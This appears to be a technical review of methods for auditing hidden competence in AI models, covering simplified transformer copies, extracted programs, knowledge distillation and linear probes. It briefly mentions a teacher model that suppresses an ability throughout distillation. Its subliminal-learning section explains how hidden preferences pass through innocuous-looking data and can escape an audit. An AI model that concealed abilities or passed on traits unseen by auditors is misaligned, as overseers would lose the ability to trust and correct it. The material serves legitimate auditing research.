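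When a test string's pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, a copy with only four dimensions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. When the pattern was new, the original was still almost always right, but the copy's predictions diverged considerably. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. At depths 11 and 12, even a copy with eight dimensions failed on some of the strings that the original got right.

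On new patterns, the copies tended to attend to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. This suggests that they still represented whether a depth was odd or even, but had lost some of the finer differences between depths. Those differences hardly matter on familiar strings. SVD probably discards them because they account for little of the variation in the vectors.

The residual, meaning the cases where the copy and the original disagreed, was almost empty on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it consisted mostly of correct answers that the original reached by a general procedure the copy had only partly preserved. An auditor who knew only the copy would have underestimated the original, but could have found where by examining the disagreements. This supports the hypothesis that residuals concentrate where a model's cognition is unexplained.

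In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the best-matching token. This copy was faithful to the original except on the deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better. The residual there reflected a weakness in the original, which often gave the correct bracket the most weight but spread too much over the others.

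The researchers also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time (a head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer) and measured how often each simplified copy agreed with the original, counting only cases that the original got right. The copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was larger for predictions that need an exact procedure, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

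This evidence is limited because the models were small and their abilities were not hidden. Friedman and colleagues could measure those abilities directly with tests they had designed. They also suggest that fitting the simplified copies to unfamiliar data might shrink some of the gaps. Still, the results give an auditor a reason to look for disagreements between a model and its simplified copy on inputs unlike those used to fit the copy, especially on tasks that require an exact procedure.

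### Programs extracted from transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the opposite of sophistication in models that rules failed to describe. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The researchers translated small trained transformers into a version of RASP, removed every part that made little difference to the output, and replaced complicated operations with simple ones where they could. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

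The models had trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and the researchers tested whether they could also handle inputs of up to 150. Taking the best model for each of 28 tasks, the results were as follows:

| | Program extracted | No program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Model handled longer inputs | 17 | 5 |
| Model did not | 0 | 6 |

Every model that yielded a short program had learned a general method. Of the 11 models that yielded no program, six had not learned a general method and presumably relied on a mix of shortcuts. A large residual was therefore a sign of *less* general competence in these models. The other five had learned a general method, but the extraction missed it. For example, it recovered programs for nested brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, because one technical step failed on that model.

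This seems to conflict with the bracket study because the two groups fitted their surrogates to different data. Friedman and colleagues used only training strings, so the ability to handle new patterns ended up in the residual. Huang and colleagues ran their extraction on inputs of all lengths up to 150, so the program could capture a general method if there was one. Their program for brackets nested up to four deep has only four lines, although it handles one kind of bracket rather than 20. So an ability can appear in the residual just because nobody fitted the surrogate to the inputs that reveal it. An auditor can check for this by refitting the surrogate on those inputs. If a short rule then accounts for the disagreements, the auditor has found a definite procedure. Otherwise, shortcuts and errors become more likely, though the model may still have an ability too complicated for the rules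 to capture.

Huang and colleagues also found that the random seed affected whether a model learned to handle longer inputs. A researcher who ignores every residual that varies between training runs could therefore miss a real ability.

Extracting programs from language models trained on ordinary text is harder. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) asked a language model to write Python programs that reproduce the attention patterns of individual heads. The best programs overlapped with the real patterns by an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. Replacing the best-fitting quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%.

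High overlap doesn't always mean that a program has explained something important. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. Hayes and colleagues think that most of these heads contribute very little. Programs did clearly better than deletion only for the heads replaced later, which contribute more and were harder to describe. Rules that cover a large share of a model's parts may therefore account for a much smaller share of what those parts achieve.

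Behavior that one kind of rule misses may follow another kind of rule. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features in GPT-2 with rules such as "if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is 'speaks', make 'English' more likely". About 100 rules of this form described most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. Some of the misses came from exceptions, such as "Montreal" making "English" less likely. Such exceptions affected more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and a person can read them as easily as the original rules.

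A residual that grows in a regular way can also show where a model does extra processing. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined TabPFNv2, a transformer that reads a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others. The surrogate was a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the model's attention in one late layer. The correlation between the vote and the model's probabilities averaged 0.93 with two possible labels but only 0.80 with ten. The researchers traced the difference to later processing that the vote leaves out. The vote was also about 5 percentage points less accurate than the model, so at least some of the residual was useful.

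### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng makes a much stronger claim, that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly those that no set of readable rules can capture. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules.
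4. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument is weakest in moving from step 3 to step 4. In step 3, "expert system" means any set of readable rules that could exist. The evidence for step 4 concerns the systems that engineers built, mainly in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said. Cheng argues, plausibly, that these systems disappointed because specialists can't put most of their knowledge into words. But someone who extracts rules from a trained network doesn't depend on what a specialist can say.

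Step 4 is false as a claim about all possible rule sets, because a set of rules can match a model exactly, though it may be enormous. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be turned into a single decision tree that behaves identically on every input, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Huang and colleagues proved that every transformer like GPT-2 has an exactly equivalent RASP program, provided that the steps that rescale its activations are linear. The program's size grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. One four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the researchers then cut to three.

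Cheng could reasonably reply that nobody can read 16 million lines, but this changes the premise to the claim that no set of rules short enough for a person to understand can match a large language model. That claim is probably true, and Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem implies that there will be a residual, but the residual could consist of errors and memorised exceptions.

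The conclusion also goes beyond the argument. If rules can't cover everything a model does, some of its behaviour lies outside them, but not necessarily all the valuable behaviour. Sorting a list and copying a string are useful abilities, and Huang and colleagues extracted readable programs for both. Revision can also extend what a readable model captures. In the Moral Machine study, the readable model performed as well as the neural network after a few rounds of revision.

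Cheng gives another reason to expect a permanent gap: language and logic are discrete while networks are continuous, so any description in words loses information. But readable rules can include numbers and weighted sums, as the formulas for patient risk did, and they can approximate a continuous function very closely. Whether the lost detail matters depends on the case. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are still useful for science and safety.

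### What high agreement can hide

If a surrogate matches a model closely, it is natural to assume that it has captured most of what makes the model good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network had a fidelity of 0.92, measured as R², the share of the variance in the network's predictions that it reproduced. Eshbaugh then compared three models with the real costs:

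| Model | R² on real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The surrogate missed only 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, yet it was far less accurate than the network. Its linear form explains only part of the gap, since an ordinary linear model reached 0.78. The rest must come from training the surrogate on the network's predictions instead of the real costs. So a small residual can contain much of a model's advantage.

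Eshbaugh's other experiment used California house prices. The network and its surrogate trained on the middle 80% of the data by income. Fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the top 10%, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group, so the residual contained useful knowledge. In the top group, the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower, so the residual made the network's predictions less accurate overall.

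Two models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each of 11 language models could stand in for another, mainly using 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. It first compared how strongly each pair of models favoured "yes" over "no", then compared how much deleting one sentence at a time changed the two models' answers. The median r² (the squared correlation) was 0.718 for the answers, but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Random variation doesn't explain the gap on sentences, because repeated measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913.

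Agreement on answers is high partly because most models get the yes-or-no answer right. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median r² for the answers fell to 0.498, close to the 0.428 for the effects of deletions. Among questions whose correct answer was "no", the two figures were 0.407 and 0.429. Among only the questions that both models got right, agreement was about 0.2 on the strength of the answers and more than 0.5 on the effects of deletions. Models therefore don't always agree more on answers than on reasons.

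Agreement on reasons was also uneven. Chlenski and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. In the third of the questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help distinguish these questions from the rest.

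An auditor can look for this kind of hidden disagreement by computing a residual on changes as well as on answers. If x′ is the input x with one sentence removed, and M and S are the log-odds that the model and the surrogate give to "yes", the residual is

[M(x) − M(x′)] − [S(x) − S(x′)]

If the surrogate and the model both start at log-odds of 2, and deleting a sentence from the passage moves the surrogate to 1.8 and the model to −1, the ordinary residual on the original question is zero but the residual on the change is 2.8. The deletion affected the model far more than the surrogate. Some of that difference may arise because a passage with a sentence missing may be unlike anything either model normally sees.

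## What does it mean when a distilled student falls short of its teacher?

A student network is more flexible than a set of readable rules, so it should leave a smaller residual. If the student still fails on questions that its teacher answers correctly, the teacher may have an ability the student could not acquire. Like any other surrogate, the student can also fall short because it has too little capacity, training or data, and its initial weights may matter too.

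### What the student learns to match

Distillation can train a student to match the teacher's answers, its full output probabilities or its written reasoning. Suppose a teacher assigns a photograph 70% to "cat", 20% to "fox" and 10% to "dog". A student trained on these probabilities learns that this cat looks more like a fox than a dog, which a student trained only on the answer "cat" does not.

The usual loss for one example combines the correct label, y, with the teacher's probabilities:

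L = (1 − α) H(y, p_S) + α KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

H(y, p_S) is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, and α sets how much the student relies on the teacher. At α = 1, the correct label has no effect, and the loss is the residual on that example.

Engineers often soften both sets of probabilities by dividing the models' raw scores by a temperature. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 4. At the higher temperature, the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for unlikely answers more closely.

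With language models, engineers often use written reasoning instead. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher writes out its reasoning for each problem, the engineers discard attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the student learns to make the remaining text more probable. This requires only text, so it works even if a company hides the teacher's probabilities or the two models split text into different tokens.

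### Why a student of the same size can disagree

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), the classic study of distillation gaps, tested the possible causes one by one on image classifiers.

A student can fall short of its teacher even when it has enough capacity to match it. Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as its teacher (self-distillation), so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. With a small network and handwritten digits, students agreed with their teachers on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the training data.

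The researchers then distilled a group of five networks into one student and tried many ways of varying the training images. The best improved agreement slightly, to 86% from 84.5% with ordinary crops and flips. In another test, they used images that the teacher had not trained on, and agreement still reached only about 85%.

**Optimisation.** Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. In one self-distillation experiment, a perfect match was possible, but the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

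**Starting weights.** The researchers also started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, students still reached a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training did not help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for random weights.

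So the residual between two networks with exactly the same capabilities can cover more than a fifth of the test images. The student can even be more accurate than its teacher. This happened in self-distillation with only the original training images, and it was possible only because the student failed to copy the teacher faithfully.

High agreement between a student and its teacher can also mislead, because accurate models often agree even when neither learned from the other. If three unrelated models are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, the 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled a student from a separate teacher, and it often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

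### Compression and rare examples

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for disagreements between pruned and unpruned networks that recur across many training runs. Pruning makes a network smaller by setting many of its weights to zero during training. The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and 30 without it, then flagged every image for which a pruned group's most common label differed from the unpruned group's.

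Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.7% to 72.6%. But the most common label changed on 10.3% of the images. To find out what was unusual about the flagged images, the researchers asked 85 people to examine a sample of 1,230 flagged and unflagged ones:

| Feature of the image | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |
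| Several objects | 59% | 40% |
| Requires a fine distinction | 44% | 9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 6% | 3% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

Pruning probably did remove some real ability to make fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression does the most harm on rarer kinds of example. Much of the remaining disagreement has little to do with ability. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, either label is reasonable, and the two groups of networks may just have settled on different ones. The unpruned networks gave the listed label on only about 40% of the flagged images, so by that standard they were usually wrong too.

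### Students copy mistakes

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares what students learn from a teacher's right and wrong answers. The study covers more than 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text, and tests distilled students against two controls. One control had the same starting weights as the teacher but trained independently on the data in a different order. The other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability.

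When distillation made students clearly more like their teachers, most of the added agreement was on the teachers' mistakes. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and about 2 points where it was right. Since these models predicted the next character correctly about 57% of the time, roughly three-quarters of the added agreement was on mistakes.

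The loss function helps to explain this. For an incorrect answer k, the derivative of L with respect to the student's raw score for k is

p_S(k) − α p_T(k)

Training raises the student's score for k when p_S(k) is below α p_T(k) and lowers it when p_S(k) is above, so p_S(k) settles at α p_T(k). If the teacher gives 20% to "fox" for a photograph of a cat and α is 0.9, the loss pushes the student towards giving "fox" 18%. Without the teacher, the loss would push that probability towards zero.

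Part of the imbalance is probably a ceiling effect. Two competent models already agree on most questions that either gets right, so distillation has more room to increase agreement on mistakes. Still, a teacher can pass on particular errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on text with "the" changed to "tha". At α = 0.9, its students wrote "tha" about 436 times in a test, compared with 106 for an independently trained control.

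Better accuracy after distillation is weak evidence that the student has acquired the teacher's abilities, because the students of the fake teacher were often the most accurate. On one set of photographs they reached 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for students of the real teacher, though in the Shakespeare experiment the real teacher did help more. A larger student with a smaller residual may also just be a better copy of the teacher's mistakes. As the student's width increased from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the extra agreement on correct answers grew by a factor of about 2.4, while the extra agreement on mistakes grew by a factor of more than five.

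### Similar outputs from different mechanisms

A student can match its teacher's answers and still work differently inside. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers. Both models can continue a sequence such as 1, 2, 3 when other words separate the numbers. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the right number to the last number in the sequence, as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They then disabled important attention heads one at a time:

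| What the head does | Change in GPT-2's preference | Change in DistilGPT2's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the final position | −42% | −73% |
| Helps to find the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student depended much more on each head than the teacher did, probably because it had fewer backups. It had also merged the work of two teacher layers into one and dropped a head that detected repeated items. A residual that only records right and wrong answers would miss these differences. They could matter on unusual inputs, where a student with fewer backups may fail even if the teacher doesn't.

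Haskins and Adams also argue that the gap in outputs is a poor guide to internal similarity, which they measure with a score for how closely the parts of two models correspond. In a version of the task with number words, BERT and its student had a much smaller output gap than the GPT-2 pair (0.66 against 5.53) but a lower similarity score (0.84 against 0.94). However, both BERT models preferred the wrong word on average, which weakens the comparison, since their outputs were close partly because neither could do the task.

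### When distillation damages the student

Researchers who distil written reasoning often worry about a "capacity gap", in which a small student learns less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on this gap and also measured the student's score before distillation, which those experiments had left out. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In most cases, training on the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems made the students worse at mathematics, so the earlier comparisons between teachers had mostly measured which one lowered the student's score less.

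The researchers then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, 8 of which showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared a teacher that wrote short solutions with one that wrote long ones, distillation reliably helped on 10 tasks, only 2 of which showed signs of a gap. If one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students usually did at least as well as the other's. Capacity gaps therefore seem real but inconsistent, and a student's failure isn't good evidence of a capacity gap.

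Distillation can make a student worse even when its teacher is at least as capable. Qwen models lost accuracy on hard mathematics problems after training on ordinary chat responses from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Across many pairs of models, the overall trend predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student had initially performed equally well. The most likely reason is that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and uses it badly. Students trained on a weaker model's responses usually recovered after a little more training on chat responses they had written before distillation. In such cases, the residual points to a competence hidden in the student rather than the teacher.

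Some of the remaining gap is just style. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) used a language model to tell a Qwen teacher's responses from its student's. The judge's accuracy was 15.8 percentage points above chance before distillation and 8.1 points above afterwards. The differences were clearest on prompts about style and format, slightly perturbed prompts, and technical questions. Only the technical questions suggest a gap in knowledge, and even there the judge may have relied on other differences.

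### Subliminal learning

Closing the gap doesn't necessarily explain the teacher either, because a student can acquire traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats.
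2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train the student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often becomes more likely to say "cat", although it has seen only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues' theory, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Here is a simplified version. Suppose fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small step *d*. On some unrelated inputs, its outputs change by about J*d*, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference between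 its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by ηJᵀJ*d*, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

*d* · (ηJᵀJ*d*) = η‖J*d*‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. If *d* made the teacher prefer cats, the student's step will usually include some of the same change. The theory covers only one step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same alignment throughout training. The theory also requires the teacher to stay close to the shared starting weights. That is probably why the teacher's initial weights didn't help in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, where the teachers had trained from scratch and moved far from those weights.

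*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found evidence that arbitrary quirks in the weights carry an animal preference from teacher to student. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations between animals and numbers carried the preference.

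Starting from the same model as the teacher helps a student pick up the teacher's preferences, but it isn't essential. Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's number lists and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did. With the small language model Pythia, 97% of students did so when teacher and student were copies of the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage.

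The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, although Tang and colleagues observed it with full training in Pythia. The effect depended on the prompt too. In one experiment, a student named the wolf about 50% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training.

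An auditor who distils a model on harmless data could therefore produce a student that shares the model's hidden preference. The residual on questions about that preference would be close to zero, and the auditor could not tell why from the training data. Using a student from another model family reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### A design that could isolate competence

These studies suggest an experiment that could separate an ability from the other causes of a gap. An auditor would start with questions whose answers are known and record each student's score before distillation. The next step is to train students of several sizes on the same teacher outputs, perhaps ten of each size with different random seeds. One group should have the teacher's own architecture, as the self-distillation control. For each size, the auditor takes the students' most common answer to each question,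 as Hooker and colleagues did, and lists the questions that the teacher gets right and the small students get wrong. The pattern of failures narrows down the cause:

| Where the failures occur | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| In some seeds but not others | Chance in training |
| On questions the student could answer before distillation | Damage from distillation |
| In students of the teacher's size too, even on training examples | Failed optimisation |
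| In students of the teacher's size too, but only on new examples | Too little data, or the wrong data |
| Only in the smaller students, across nearly all seeds | Too little capacity |

Suppose the list has 100 questions. If most students of the teacher's size also fail on 60 of them, lack of capacity can't be the reason for those 60. If the small students could answer another 15 before distillation, 25 remain. These may require an ability that needs a larger network, or facts that a larger network has room to memorise. The auditor can check by writing new versions of the 25. If the teacher solves the new versions of 20 and the small students still fail them, those 20 are good evidence of a competence that the small students lack.

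The 60 questions need a different test, because they may depend on an ability that students can't acquire from the teacher's outputs. The auditor can add training examples of the same kind, include the teacher's written reasoning, or start a student partway towards the teacher's final weights. If a student then succeeds, the earlier failure came from the data or the optimisation. If students match the teacher on the added examples but still fail on new ones, the teacher may be using a method that its outputs don't reveal.

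A shortfall that persists across seeds may still come from errors in the answer key, since those persist too, so the auditor should check the key for every question that remains. Comparing the student with students of a separate teacher also helps, because it shows how much of the student's agreement with its own teacher comes from general accuracy rather than imitation.

The main obstacle is cost. Mason-Williams and colleagues could train thousands of models because they were small, but repeatedly training a student as large as a frontier language model would be extremely expensive. Outside auditors also don't have the weights. They could still vary the size, seed and family of smaller students, but without the self-distillation control they couldn't tell whether a student fell short because it lacked capacity or because optimisation failed. Even the full design would miss an ability that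 the teacher suppresses throughout distillation, because a student could match every output without having that ability.

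## What does it mean when a linear probe fails?

A teacher model's activations may contain traces of an ability that never appears in its outputs. A linear probe is the simplest tool for looking for these traces, but its results are easy to misread. The probe can fail when the model does have the ability, or succeed by finding information the model can't use.

### How to train and score a probe

A linear probe predicts a label from the model's activation vector *h* at one layer and one token. For a yes-or-no label, it usually has the form

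p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the model alone. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs that it did not train on. Most studies fit a separate probe to each layer and use more held-out data to choose the best one.

Plain accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of the statements in a test are true, a probe that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the probe's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. Another common score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Both scores are 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. An AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

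### Four possible outcomes

| | Model shows the ability | Model does not show the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | The activations contain the information in a linear form. The model may or may not use it. | The model may have a hidden competence, or it may have information that it can't turn into an answer. |
| Probe fails | The model has the ability, but the probe has not found how it represents the property. | The model may lack the ability, but a different probe or prompt might still find it. |

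When both the probe and the model fail, comparing the model with others can help show whether the information is missing. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) compared nine pairs of models from different families. Of the facts that at least one model in a pair did not know, 75% to 91% were unknown to both. For known facts, the overlap was 16% to 61%. The paper concludes that the unknown facts are missing from the models, probably because of shared gaps in their training data. But the models did not know most of the facts in the test, so much of the overlap in unknown facts would have happened by chance.

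When the model succeeds and the probe fails, at least four explanations are possible. The model may encode the property nonlinearly, encode it at another layer or token, or never represent it as the researcher defined it. The probe's training data may also be poor.

### An example of nonlinear encoding

Suppose a model's activations contain two features. The first, a, is 1 if a sentence contains "not". The second, b, is 1 if the sentence pairs a city with the right country. The sentence is true when exactly one of them is 1, a relation called exclusive or (XOR):

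| Sentence | a | b | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | no |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no |

A linear probe can read a or b perfectly, but it can't read truth, because it would need a score w₁a + w₂b + c that is positive for both true sentences and negative for both false ones. The scores of the two true sentences add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two false sentences, so this sum would have to be both positive and negative. A logistic probe trained on equal numbers of the four sentences gives each of them a 50% chance of being true.

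A nonlinear probe can compute a + b − 2ab, which is always correct, but the model itself may never do this computation. The model represents both a and b, but nothing here shows that it combines them. If it had computed the truth of each sentence and stored the result along a separate direction, the linear probe would have succeeded.

### A property the researchers defined differently

Something very similar happened with a small transformer trained on Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only lists of moves, yet its top choice was legal 99.99% of the time. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes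 on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% with the old ones. A disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The model had a simple linear representation of whose disc it was, rather than of its colour.

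A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the model it is applied. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention step and 98.9% just after it. A researcher who probed only before that step could have wrongly concluded that the model did not track empty squares.

### Circles and magnitudes

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to calculate with days and months.

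Suppose day k, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, is at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). A linear probe that predicts k explains only about 66% of the variance in k, because Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle but six apart as numbers. A linear probe can predict the two coordinates exactly. Engels and colleagues still call such features linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a plane.

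Choosing a probe with the right shape can change the result a lot. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes with sine-wave structure and read numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several models, though OLMo 2 32B did not follow the pattern. Earlier work had strongly underestimated how accurate these representations are.

Sometimes even a standard nonlinear probe fails. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and has to store the whole sequence in a single vector. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, repeated at least 95% of the sequences perfectly. They did so by giving each symbol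 one direction, whatever its position, and using the vector's magnitude to record the position:

h ≈ s₁e(x₁) + s₂e(x₂) + s₃e(x₃) + …

Here e(x) is the vector for symbol x, and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ shrink rapidly. This encoding is a little like storing 4, 7 and 2 as the number 472. The network reads off the largest term, subtracts it and moves on to the next. Linear probes and ordinary nonlinear ones could not recover the sequence all at once, but a probe that read and subtracted one symbol at a time recovered it almost perfectly.

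Editing the vector confirmed this explanation. In the networks whose vectors had 64 numbers, replacing a symbol at the appropriate scale produced the intended new sequence 87% of the time, while edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked. In the largest networks, those linear edits worked every time. It isn't clear whether large language models use magnitudes in this way, so the result is mainly proof that the usual probes can fail on a competent network.

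### Control tasks and usable information

A more flexible probe is less likely to miss a property but more likely to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. Their probes labelled words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

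| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by over 21 on the random one, so we can learn little about the model from the small gain on the real task.

Control tasks, such as testing a probe on random labels, are still useful. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vector worked although the researchers could not read the answer through the model's own output layer. A nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of those cases, and no method they tried could read it in the other five. For another task, naming the colour of an object, the researchers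 rejected the nonlinear probe's result because the probe did at least as well on random labels. With the real labels, the correct answer was among its top ten 82% to 88% of the time.

A control task has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Earlier steps helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a step's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among steps at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat their controls.

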